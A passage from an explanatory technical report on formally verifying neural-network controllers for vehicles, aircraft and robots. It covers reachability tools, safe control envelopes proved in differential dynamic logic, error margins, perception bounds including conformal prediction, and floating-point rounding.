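A computed set can differ greatly from real behaviour. In the docking benchmark, simulated runs look stable, but the set that CORA computes explodes over time. JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, which allows a higher speed at a greater distance and is the only nonlinear one in the competition. For the pole benchmark, they suspect the frequent decisions. This fits the formula for error growth, since a decision every 0.02 seconds means 500 chances to add error in ten seconds.

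Splitting the starting set reduces the error but takes more computing time. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes, which helps to explain why it needed almost an hour. Changing how a controller is trained can make verification faster. In the robot task, developers trained one controller on single states and another on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA proved the second controller safe about 180 times as fast as the first, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

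Verification tools still have difficulty with systems that switch between networks according to a rule. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a system gives a pilot climb and descent advisories using nine networks, one for each previous advisory. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this switching, so their developers wrote special code. The specification also requires safety for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools examined fixed strategies. The system is safe for two of the four initial climb rates when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and for one when the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The second strategy may not be the worst case, because a choice that looks worst for one second can lead to better advisories later.

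The verdict can also depend on how often the network updates its command. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range in time. The fourth, immrax, found a violation because it models the network as updating continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. An auditor therefore has to treat the update period as part of the claim.

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the list of solved problems is almost the same as in 2025. For an operator, the short time covered is a larger limitation. A proof that a car keeps its distance for five seconds gives little assurance about an hour on a motorway. A reachability tool could cover unlimited time if it found a set that the system's motion maps back into itself, but inflated sets seldom fit back inside the sets they came from.

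### Proving a loose controller safe first

A control envelope specifies which actions are allowed in each state, but not which one to take. For the toy vehicle, a suitable envelope allows any speed u below 2x. If x is above 0 and u is below 2x, the next position, x − u/2, is also above 0. Since this holds for every step, the vehicle never reaches the obstacle. A condition that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves, such as x > 0, is called an invariant.

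*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses an envelope of the same form. The controller may choose any velocity v for which p + Tv > 0, where p is the car's position and T is the longest time between decisions. The toy envelope is the case where v = −u and T = 0.5.

The remaining check is whether each single decision of the toy system sets a speed below 2x. Above x = 0.5 it does, because the speed is 2x − 1. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the speed is 1 − 2x, which is below 2x only if x is above 0.25. The only violation is therefore at x = 0.25, the state that led to the collision. If the rule stopped the vehicle below 0.3 instead, the system would pass the check and never reach the obstacle. A property of one decision can therefore establish safety over many if it preserves an invariant, which the speed limit of 0.7 does not do.

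*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE, which models the system as a program in differential dynamic logic (dL). Such a program can assign a value, pick any value, test a condition, let a differential equation run for some time, and repeat a block any number of times. A dL formula can state that a condition holds after every possible run. Users prove these formulas in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover that can handle even differential equations without closed-form solutions.

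The paper's main example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when it is closing), and a the rate at which v changes. The network takes p and v as inputs and outputs a. The paper's formulas mix two sign conventions for a. Here, a is positive when the following car slows down, and full braking means a = B.

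When the gap is closing, full braking uses up a distance of v²/(2B) before the two cars move at the same speed. The invariant requires the gap to be larger than that:

2Bp > v².

Full braking leaves 2Bp − v² unchanged, so it always preserves the invariant. (Teuber and colleagues write ≥ instead of >, but if the two sides are equal, full braking brings the gap to exactly 0.) The envelope always allows full braking. It also allows any other a within the car's limits if the invariant will still hold T seconds later:

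2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)².

A further condition excludes cases in which the gap would close completely between two decisions and then reopen.

Suppose T is 0.1 and B is 100, the values that Teuber and colleagues use, and the gap is 5 and closing at 25. Full braking needs a distance of 3.125, so the state satisfies the invariant. If the car held its speed for time T, the gap would shrink to 2.5, which is less than the 3.125 it would still need to stop. By the inequality, the envelope allows any a from just above 21.6 up to 100. The network can output any value in that range, for instance one that makes the ride comfortable. The paper gives no units, but in metres and seconds a braking rate of 100 would be about ten times gravity, so these are test values for the method and do not describe a real car.

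### From the envelope to a question about the network

Once someone has proved the envelope safe, an existing method called ModelPlex derives a formula from it. The formula takes the current state and a proposed action, and is true only if the envelope allows that action. VerSAILLE then uses a network verifier to search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action makes the formula false.

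If the verifier shows that no such state exists, the system stays safe indefinitely. The proof is by induction, as in the toy example. The system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, the network chooses an action the envelope allows, and the envelope proof guarantees that the next state also satisfies the invariant. States outside the invariant do not matter because the system never reaches them.

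Teuber and colleagues state this conclusion in dL by describing the network as a dL program with exactly the same behaviour, which they call its nondeterministic mirror. The mirror would be far too large for KeYmaera X to analyse, so the network verifier analyses the network instead, and a general theorem transfers the result to the dL program.

The guarantee can also be limited to a range of states. The cruise-control proof covers gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200, because the network was trained only on data in that range. The method excludes every run that goes beyond these limits. If the front car pulls more than 100 ahead, the proof does not rule out the network accelerating hard and closing the gap too fast to stop.

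### Polynomial conditions in any logical arrangement

The cruise-control query contains v² and nested "and" and "or" conditions. Network verifiers usually accept only linear conditions in a fixed format, with one list of conditions on the inputs and a list of alternative unsafe outputs. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which breaks a complicated polynomial query into simple linear ones that an existing verifier can check.

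Mosaic first bounds each polynomial above and below with straight lines. For v between −30 and −20, for example, v² is at least −50v − 625 and at most −50v − 600. Mosaic adds these bounds as extra conditions and keeps the original polynomials for later.

Next, a SAT solver divides up the query. Ordinary DPLL(T) passes one assignment at a time to the arithmetic solver. This repeats work when that solver is a network verifier that pushes a whole region of inputs through the network, because many assignments have the same input conditions and differ only in what they require of the output. Mosaic avoids this with two loops. The outer loop finds a consistent set of input conditions, which defines a tile of the input space. The inner loop collects all the unsafe output conditions that could apply within that tile. The verifier then receives a single query per tile, and no two tiles overlap. In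 a small example in the paper, this reduces the number of queries from seven to three.

Mosaic greatly reduces the number of queries on aircraft collision avoidance by grouping combinations of conditions by tile. For one network, it generates about 19,000 queries for about 66,700 possible combinations, a reduction by a factor of 3.5. The logic alone allows 39 trillion combinations, but comparing against that figure overstates the reduction because a solver can exclude most of them as arithmetically impossible.

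The straight-line bounds can still produce spurious violations. To rule these out, Mosaic examines the region around each violation in which no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The whole network is a single linear formula within that region, so an SMT solver can substitute the formula and check the original polynomial conditions exactly. The only unknowns are the network's inputs, however many neurons it has. The cruise controller has two inputs. If the solver finds no real violation, Mosaic discards the region and continues. This exact check makes the method complete as well as sound for piecewise linear networks.

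### Results for cars, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues implemented the method for ReLU networks in a tool called N³V. In a cruise controller with 256 ReLUs, N³V found unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs, and some of those actions led to crashes in simulation. One crash began near the state in the worked example, with a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25.

The team used the list of unsafe regions to repair the network. They retrained it with about 13% of the practice runs starting in those regions, and repeated this once. The new network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a separate emergency brake would have to take over. N³V proved it safe everywhere else in 124 seconds at the standard setting. On the same query, six general-purpose solvers, including Z3, cvc5 and MathSAT, returned "unknown", ran out of memory, or were still running after 12 hours.

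For aircraft, the team used a safe envelope published earlier by Jeannin and colleagues. They analysed VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs, which are larger than the ones in ARCH-COMP. The intruder flies level, at most 8,000 feet above or below the other aircraft, and 6 to 40 seconds remain before the two could meet. A near mid-air collision means they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each row of the table covers the network that runs after a particular advisory.

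| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Total time | First violation found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h | 0.97 h |
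| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h | 0.53 h |

In one of the violations, the network's advice to the pilot changes from climb to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The team needed the exact check at the end of Mosaic to prove the "do not climb" network safe, because the straight-line bounds produced spurious violations.

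The two safe networks do not make the system safe, because either can issue an advisory that switches the system to one of the unsafe networks a second later. The analysis also omits the advisory "clear of conflict". When the team allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found collisions even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

An airship example shows why good test results can be misleading. A network trained to steer around obstacles in random wind flew for 30,000 steps without a crash, but N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions become dangerous only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when each gust is random but may be more common in real wind.

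Teuber and colleagues also gave the large cruise-control network to four reachability tools from the 2022 edition of ARCH-COMP, with only 0.009% of the states to cover. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR reached no verdict. The comparison favours N³V because it started from a finished proof about the car's motion, while the other tools had to work out the motion themselves. The tools have also changed since 2022, and the 2026 cruise-control results cover five seconds, though for a different network and set of starting states.

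In a second experiment, the team tried to use NNV to prove that the car never leaves the invariant, which would have established safety for unlimited time. NNV could not represent the curved boundary 2Bp = v², so they had to leave out states close to it, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" the original network for a range of gaps even though the network had known violations there.

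### Who supplies the invariant

Reachability analysis needs no invariant. An auditor supplies the network, the equations of motion and a set of starting states, and the tool computes which states the system could reach within a limited time. The envelope method covers unlimited time, but someone has to find an invariant and prove that it holds. Decades of control theory help with this for aircraft and cars, but it may be the hardest part of the audit for an unfamiliar machine.

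Several groups are trying to automate the search for safe envelopes. Kabra, Laurent and Mitsch are among the developers of CESAR, an algorithm that computes safe envelopes for a range of control problems. Abate describes a different approach, in which a neural network learns the invariant from sample runs. An SMT solver then checks the required conditions over all states, and the process repeats if it finds a state where they fail. Early errors in the network do no harm, because only the solver's check counts as proof.

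The same division of labour makes language models useful here. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X to check. After each failed attempt, the model summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. It proved all five test problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them. The model solved only two when given a full list of its earlier attempts instead of a summary. The cooling problem had taken a human expert three days. The system also constructed verified envelopes for four of the five problems.

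In one problem, a forest department can add predators and prey at unpredictable intervals and must keep both populations above a minimum. The solution is to add animals until the two populations balance, after which both stay constant for any length of time. Five problems are a small sample, and none has a neural controller. The approach is still promising for audits because a bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot make the prover accept a false theorem.

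With either method, a correct proof can still rest on a poor model of the world. Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control guarantee has no time limit but assumes that the front car never brakes. The ARCH-COMP version covers only five seconds but includes a front car that suddenly slows down, which is closer to what a driver worries about. An operator who cared about sudden braking would need a different envelope and a new proof.

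Envelopes are easier to reuse when details change. The proof treats the braking limit B and the decision interval T as symbols, so it holds for any values that meet its assumptions. If developers retrain the network or fit weaker brakes, they need to repeat only the network check, whereas a reachability tool must analyse the motion again. But an envelope can be too strict, so a network may violate it without any danger. A violation therefore needs a follow-up simulation to check whether it leads to a collision.

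The vehicle can also check each action against the formula for allowed actions as it drives, and block any action that violates it. This removes the need for a safety proof of the network, but it requires a fallback that is safe in every state, such as full braking, and it may interrupt the network often. Proving the network safe in advance avoids these interruptions. The two methods can be combined, as with the emergency brake for very small gaps.

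### Envelopes for machines that round

The envelope proofs described so far treat every quantity as an exact real number that changes continuously, but real controllers act at intervals, round their calculations, and move their brakes and motors imprecisely. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* points to a gap between reachability studies, which usually ignore the fixed-point numbers common in small onboard computers, and methods for producing accurate fixed-point networks, which assume the original network was safe. Fixed-point numbers keep a set number of digits after the point.

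In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) build errors in sensing, calculation and actuation into the envelope proof. They model control as a game in which the Demon chooses control actions to try to keep the system safe, and the Angel introduces the errors. The title refers to this reversal of the usual roles. If the Demon can keep the system safe against all errors up to a given size, the guarantee still holds when the real errors are no larger than that.

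Suppose rounding can raise the network's output in the toy system by up to d. The speed stays within the envelope if the exact output plus d is below 2x. With the rule changed to stop the vehicle below 0.3, the tightest case is x = 0.3, where the network returns 0.4 and the limit is 0.6, so the system tolerates any d below 0.2. This allowance does not shrink as the vehicle moves, because each decision starts from the current position. In reachability analysis, however, an error of the same size at every step feeds into the next set and can grow with L.

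*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) combines the two methods. A reachability tool computes a set of states from which some action can always keep the system inside the set. This set serves as the envelope, so nobody has to devise one. Because the tool rounds its calculations, its result is not fully guaranteed, so the final proof is done in dL.

Safety analysis also needs a margin for what happens between decisions. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) uses a discrete-time model to look for a set of states that an AI-controlled system never leaves. Its strict definition of proven safety enlarges this set by the discretization error and requires that the enlarged set contain no forbidden state. The paper then argues that the enlargement can be dropped on empirical grounds if the time steps are short enough. That may be reasonable engineering, but unless the remaining error is quantified,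 the result is proven only for the discrete-time model and is an estimate for the physical system.

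## How much error a safety claim can absorb

A proof about an over-approximation also covers the real system, but many useful models are only close to the system they replace. A proof about one of these models carries over to the system if the largest possible gap between the two is known and the claim holds in the model by at least that margin.

A crude model of the toy network shows why an auditor has to know the model's maximum error, not just estimate it. Suppose the auditor replaces the network with the constant 0.3 for x from 0.25 to 0.8. The network's real output there lies between 0 and 0.6, so the constant is never wrong by more than 0.3, and the speed is at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. This proves that the speed stays within the limit of 0.7. If the auditor instead estimates the error by running the network at x = 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the constant is off by exactly 0.1 each time. That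 suggests the speed never exceeds 0.4, when in fact it reaches 0.6 at x = 0.8.

### Spending the margin

The toy system's highest speed is 0.6 and the limit is 0.7, so the claim has a margin of 0.1. Two kinds of error can use it up. The distance reading may be off by up to d, and the deployed network's output may differ from the analysed network's by up to e.

If the true distance is at most 0.8, the reading is at most 0.8 + d. The analysed network's output rises twice as fast as x there, so it returns at most 0.6 + 2d. The deployed network can add e to that:

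u ≤ 0.6 + 2d + e.

The claim still holds if 2d + e is at most 0.1. If the two networks are identical, it holds for reading errors of up to 0.05, which is one metre if x = 1 stands for 20 metres. If the reading can be wrong by up to 0.02, e can be at most 0.06. The bound e has to hold for every reading up to 0.8 + d. An auditor who compared the networks only up to 0.8 would miss the readings that produce the highest speeds.

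The network's slope is 2, so it doubles any sensor error. A function's largest slope is its Lipschitz constant. With a slope of 20, the same margin would require a sensor ten times as accurate.

Different claims about the same system can have different margins. The toy envelope, which keeps the speed below twice the distance, could absorb any output error below 0.2 once the rule's threshold was 0.3, twice as much as the speed limit could. If the distance reading is too high by d, the permitted speed is 2d lower than the reading implies, so the vehicle stays safe if 2d plus the output error e is below 0.2.

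### Why rules tolerate less

One claim about the original rule is that u = 0 whenever the true distance is below 0.25. The rule makes this true if the sensor is perfect, but an imperfect sensor may read 0.26 when the vehicle is at 0.24, and the network then commands a speed of 0.48.

A better sensor reduces d, which makes the violation less frequent but no smaller. However small d is, a true distance just below 0.25 can produce a reading just above it, and the command is then almost 0.5. Near a rule's boundary, a small input error can cause a large change in output because the output jumps there, so no Lipschitz constant limits the change.

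Engineers can add a guard band, which means moving the threshold by the largest possible error, d. A rule that stops the vehicle at every reading below 0.25 + d also stops it at every true distance below 0.25. However, the vehicle stops more often. With d = 0.02, the threshold is 0.27, and the vehicle may stop at a true distance of almost 0.29.

Wherever the threshold is set, if the true distance is within d of it, the estimate can fall on either side. A guard band only moves this uncertain zone to where a mistake does less harm. That works when one of the two actions is safe, as stopping usually is for a slow robot, but not when both can be dangerous, as when a collision-avoidance system must choose between climbing and descending.

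Sometimes the designer can remove the jump instead. Suppose the toy rule also capped the speed at 4(x − 0.25) above the threshold, so that the permitted speed rose gradually from 0. A sensor error of 0.02 could then cause a speed of at most 0.08 inside the stopping zone, compared with almost 0.5 before.

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes its robustness value, a margin that measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates a requirement. The margin of a comparison such as u ≤ 0.7 is the difference between its two sides. An "or" takes the larger of its two margins, and "always" takes the smallest margin over the run.

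Suppose the requirement is that the distance is at least 0.25 or the command u is at most 0.1. At a reading of exactly 0.25, the command is 0.5, so the two margins are 0 and −0.4. The requirement's margin is the larger of these, 0, so it holds with no room for error. If the threshold is 0.3, the command is 0 for every reading below 0.3, which gives a margin of at least 0.1. For readings of 0.3 or more, the distance exceeds 0.25 by at least 0.05. The smallest margin is therefore 0.05, which is the largest sensor error this guard band can absorb.

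### Staying close over many steps

For a closed loop, the model has to stay close to the system for a whole run. The robot study by Sun and colleagues used a simulation relation, in which the model can match every move of the real system exactly. The control theorists Antoine Girard and George Pappas relaxed this in the 2000s. Their approximate simulation relation pairs real states with model states and has a precision ε. It must meet two conditions:

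1. In every pair, the outputs of the two states differ by at most ε.
2. Whenever the real system can move to a new state, the model can move to a state paired with it.

If every real starting state has a partner among the model's starting states, then every real run has a model run that stays within ε of it at every step. The real system is therefore safe if the model always stays more than ε away from every forbidden output. With ε = 0, the model's outputs match the real system's exactly, and the relation is an ordinary simulation relation.

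The second condition is hard to meet because it does not allow the gap to grow. If each step multiplies the old gap by at most L, where L is below 1, and adds at most c, the gap is at most c/(1 − L) by the earlier formula for error growth. Pairing all states within that distance of each other then meets the condition.

A guard can break the relation, because the real system and the model may be on opposite sides of it and then move very differently. One fix is to let the model take either branch near the guard, so that it can always take the same branch as the real system. This adds behaviours to the model, some of which may be unsafe. In the toy system, the fix still isn't enough, because errors double at each step just above the guard.

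### Neural abstractions

An approximate simulation relation gives the conditions for a good model but no general recipe for building one. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a neural network to serve as the model. Here the network replaces the physics, not the controller. Suppose the system's state x changes at the rate f(x), plus an unknown disturbance of size at most δ. The method trains a small ReLU network N to imitate f on sample states. An SMT solver then searches the whole region of interest for a state where

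|f(x) − N(x)| > ε − δ.

If the solver finds a state x where the error in N(x) exceeds ε, that state and others near it are added to the training samples, and the process repeats. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the state of the finished model changes at the rate N(x) + w, where w can be any disturbance of size at most ε.

Every motion of the real system is also a motion of this model. The real rate of change is within δ of f(x), and f(x) is within ε − δ of N(x), so the real rate is within ε of N(x), and the disturbance w accounts for the difference. Adding the proven error back turns a close approximation into an over-approximation, so a proof that the model is safe applies to the real system without a separate margin.

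A ReLU network is linear within each region of its inputs, so the model is a hybrid system with simple motion in each mode, which is the kind of system the existing tool SpaceEx specialises in. Abate and colleagues compared neural abstractions with Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, on six models. Flow* was much faster on two, taking 1.3 seconds on a jet engine model compared with 215 seconds for the neural abstraction. On the other four, Flow* gave no usable result, while the neural abstractions took between 19 and 308 seconds. Flow* relies on derivatives, which grow without limit in some of those models.

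The networks were tiny, with 10 to 28 hidden units and at most 32 modes. A larger network could approximate f more closely, allowing a smaller ε, but it would also create more modes for SpaceEx to analyse. The solver's search takes the most time, and Abate and colleagues describe scaling to systems with more variables as an open problem.

### When the reading comes from a camera

The solver can look for the worst error because f is a formula. No formula describes every image that a camera might take at a given distance, so nobody can prove a bound d for a vision system in the same way.

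With the original rule and an exact network, the toy system exceeds 0.7 only if the reading is above 0.85. The claim therefore still holds if the reading is up to 0.05 too high at a true distance of 0.8, or up to 0.35 too high at 0.5, and a reading that is too low never breaks it. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) builds a perception model around this kind of tolerance. For each true state, the model allows a set of possible readings. Data determine the centre of the set, and an analysis of the control program then determines a shape and size for which the system is safe. The remaining step is to measure how often the real perception system stays inside those sets.

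Other researchers replace the camera with a network that generates images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) joins this generator to the controller, forming one network that takes the vehicle's state and returns an action. Closed-loop tools can then analyse the combined network like any other controller.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the generator a few extra inputs that represent physical quantities such as lighting. A proof can then cover a stated range of lighting conditions, which the random-noise inputs of earlier generators did not allow. Part of the state space counts as resolved if the method either proves it safe or finds a failure in it, so the share resolved is not the share that is safe. On an emergency-braking benchmark with greyscale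 images, an earlier verifier left 38% of the state space unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of it with the same generator, and over 80% of a colour version with their own.

These generators approximate the camera closely but have no proven error bound. Akinwande and colleagues trained theirs on simulated images and measured its accuracy on held-out images. They state that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the model is faithful. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that failures found with a generator have the same weakness, because a crash that starts from a generated image may depend on something no camera would record. An auditor can check such a failure against real images, but has no comparable check for a proof.

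### Replacing the camera with a table

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system guides aircraft along taxiways. A network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both the camera and the network with tables of probabilities. To build these tables, they sorted the estimates into a few classes and counted how often the network confused one class with another on 11,108 images. The table below gives the result for heading.

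| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

At each step, the model draws a reading from the row for the true heading, the controller reacts to it, and the aircraft moves. The program PRISM adds up the probabilities of all sequences that take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn it by more than 35 degrees. The size of the tables depends only on the number of classes, so the method works for a network of any size. One query covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

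The probabilities are estimates, however. The network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the table lists that probability as 0, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of an accident, but they left out every confusion that had not occurred in the data, and the calculation could not get past four steps within two hours.

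The model also draws each reading independently of the last. If the aircraft is heading right, the chance of three "straight" readings in a row is 0.377³, or about 5%. But if low sun causes the first mistake, it will probably affect the next two images too, and the chance could be as high as 38%.

Pooling images from different conditions causes a related error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Suppose half of all trips are in each condition, and three wrong readings in a row cause an accident. A pooled table has an error rate of 27.4%, which gives a 2.1% chance of three in a row. The real chance is 9.8% in the dark and 0.07% in bright light, an average of 4.9%. The pooled table understates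 the average risk by more than half, and the risk in the dark by much more.

Watson and colleagues build a separate table for each condition and divide a trip into scenarios, each a single condition lasting a fixed number of steps. For each scenario, they calculate the probability of an error from every starting state and the probability of ending in every other state. They can then combine the results for consecutive scenarios. If the chance of an error is 1% in a bright stretch and 20% in the dark stretch after it, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20, or 20.8%. In practice, the second figure depends on where the first stretch leaves the aircraft, so the method tracks the final states. Watson and colleagues also give rules that bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance.

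### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction uses data to produce an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. For a system that runs repeatedly, it works as follows:

1. Run the system N times and record the largest perception error in each run.
2. Sort the N errors from smallest to largest.
3. To allow a failure rate of α, take the error in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 1,500 runs and a failure rate of 5%, the bound is the 1,426th smallest of the runs' largest errors. The largest error in a new run has at least a 95% chance of being at or below this bound.

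This depends on exchangeability, which means that the old runs and the new one would be equally likely to occur in any order. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions in the sorted list. The argument requires no formula for the camera and no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it does require enough runs, because the position in step 3 must not exceed N. A 95% bound requires at least 19 runs, and a 99.9% bound requires at least 999.

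The 95% is an average over runs. If a tenth of the runs start in a difficult place, the bound could hold in only half of those and in all the other runs, and the overall rate would still be 95%.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal bounds on perception error with reachability analysis. The reachability tool uses the bound on the perception network's error to compute the sets of states the vehicle can reach. If the errors stay within the bound, the vehicle is certain to stay within those sets. The proof adds no further chance of failure, so the result holds with the same 95% probability as the bound.

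Perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is. Waite and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute a separate bound for each, so that one difficult place does not inflate the bound everywhere else. To keep the overall failure rate at 5%, they split that 5% among the regions, so with seven regions each bound may fail in at most 0.71% of runs. Using more regions fits the bounds more closely to the errors, but each bound is then allowed to fail less often.

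Their test case was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a picture. They used 500 of 4,000 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions, the largest computed range of positions over 90 steps was 0.115 on a track 1.8 wide, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds vary by time step instead of position.

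A longer follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), gave the earlier method more data for tuning. This cut that method's largest range to 0.177, so the advantage of using regions was smaller than it first appeared. Verification also took longer with regions, at 256 hours for seven regions compared with 48 hours for the earlier method, because a computed set that overlaps several regions splits into branches. With only two regions, the computed ranges were much larger than those of the earlier method.

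### From one step to a whole journey

A perception bound that is reliable at each step can still be likely to fail at some point during a journey. If the bound holds with probability 0.999 at each step and the steps are independent, the probability that it holds for 1,000 steps in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

Steps are rarely independent, and an auditor who does not know how they are related can fall back on the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. Here the sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound only guarantees that the chance of a run without failures is at least 0. If all the failures happened in the same few runs, that chance could be as high as 0.999.

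These figures apply to the perception bound, not to the vehicle. A reading outside the bound may do no harm, but the proof no longer covers that run.

Conformal prediction can avoid this problem by treating a whole run as one data point, as Waite and colleagues do when they record the largest error in each run. If they had bounded each of the 90 steps separately and added up the failure rates, each step could fail only once in 1,800 runs for the overall guarantee to reach 95%. A bound that strict needs at least 1,799 calibration runs, and they used 1,500. Scoring whole runs reduces the minimum to 19.

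The difficulty returns when the vehicle makes many journeys. If each run has a 95% chance of staying within the bound, the chance that 100 independent runs all do so is 0.6%. Supporting a target of one failure in a million runs would take at least 999,999 calibration runs. Conformal bounds can therefore support claims about moderate failure rates, but claims about very low rates need about as much data as ordinary testing.

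Perception error counts against the same margin as any other error. If a camera measures the toy system's distance to within 0.03 in 95% of runs, the speed limit holds in at least 95% of runs as long as e is at most 0.04. If the camera is only accurate to within 0.08 in 95% of runs, the margin is too small and the argument fails, however many runs went into the calibration.

### When conditions change

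All these estimates assume that the conditions of use match those in the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their images must be representative of those seen in operation and that the distribution must not change over time. Critics can object that accidents tend to happen in unusual conditions, which the data cover worst. A conformal bound computed from data collected on dry days is not guaranteed to hold in snow. Changing the controller can also invalidate the bound, because a different controller takes the vehicle to different places, where the perception errors may be larger.

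One answer is to restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each learned component a written contract that states when its outputs are reliable, and having it report "unknown" when those conditions fail. This works best for conditions that the vehicle can measure without the network. An operator could limit TaxiNet to bright conditions and enforce the limit with a light sensor, which is much simpler than a network that reads headings. Rare exceptions then have a limited effect on the overall figure. If 3% of runs happen in fog and the other 97% match the calibration data, the bound still holds in at least 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%, of all runs, though it may never hold in the fog.

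The other answer is to monitor the network while it runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the activity of TaxiNet's neurons to derive checks that flag images the network is likely to get wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. On the test images, 82.1% passed, and the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76% among those that passed. The check rejected 1,143 of the 3,333 images with wrong headings, so about two thirds of the errors got through, even on the kind of images the researchers had data for. It also rejected 840 images that the network had read correctly.

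Retaking the picture also helps less than it does in the model. If each attempt failed independently 17.9% of the time, ten failures in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. But a dirty lens would affect all ten pictures, so the abort rate could be far higher than the model predicts, or ten similar pictures could all pass the check with the same wrong heading.

Like the run-time check on an envelope, a monitor needs a safe fallback. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex arrangement, in which a monitor switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one. A taxiing aircraft can stop and wait, but one about to land has fewer options. The simpler controller also needs information that the fault has not corrupted, so switching to it may achieve nothing if it relies on the same camera as the learned controller.

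These measures deal reasonably well with changes that somebody anticipated and can detect, because the operator can collect new runs under the new condition and recompute the bound. In the Mountain Car experiment, Waite and colleagues blurred the images, although the perception network had not been trained on blurred images, and they present the result as handling unfamiliar noise. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment shows only that fresh calibration data can restore a bound. It did not test blur that appears after calibration, when the vehicle is already in use.

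## When the deployed network or the verifier differs from the theory

In the margin calculation for the toy system, e was the largest difference between the outputs of the analysed network and the deployed one. Even if their weights are identical, e is usually not zero, because verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, while a processor keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds its results. Researchers call this mismatch the implementation gap. The verifier is also a program that may contain bugs, so a claim it reports as proved may be false even for the analysed network.

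### Why the order of addition matters

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a fixed count of binary digits and a power of 2, like scientific notation. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits and double precision keeps 53. From 2^53 to 2^54, double precision can represent only even whole numbers, so it cannot store 2^53 + 1.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition and on the precision. In double precision, adding 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. Combining 2^53 and −2^53 first gives the exact answer, 1. Added from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

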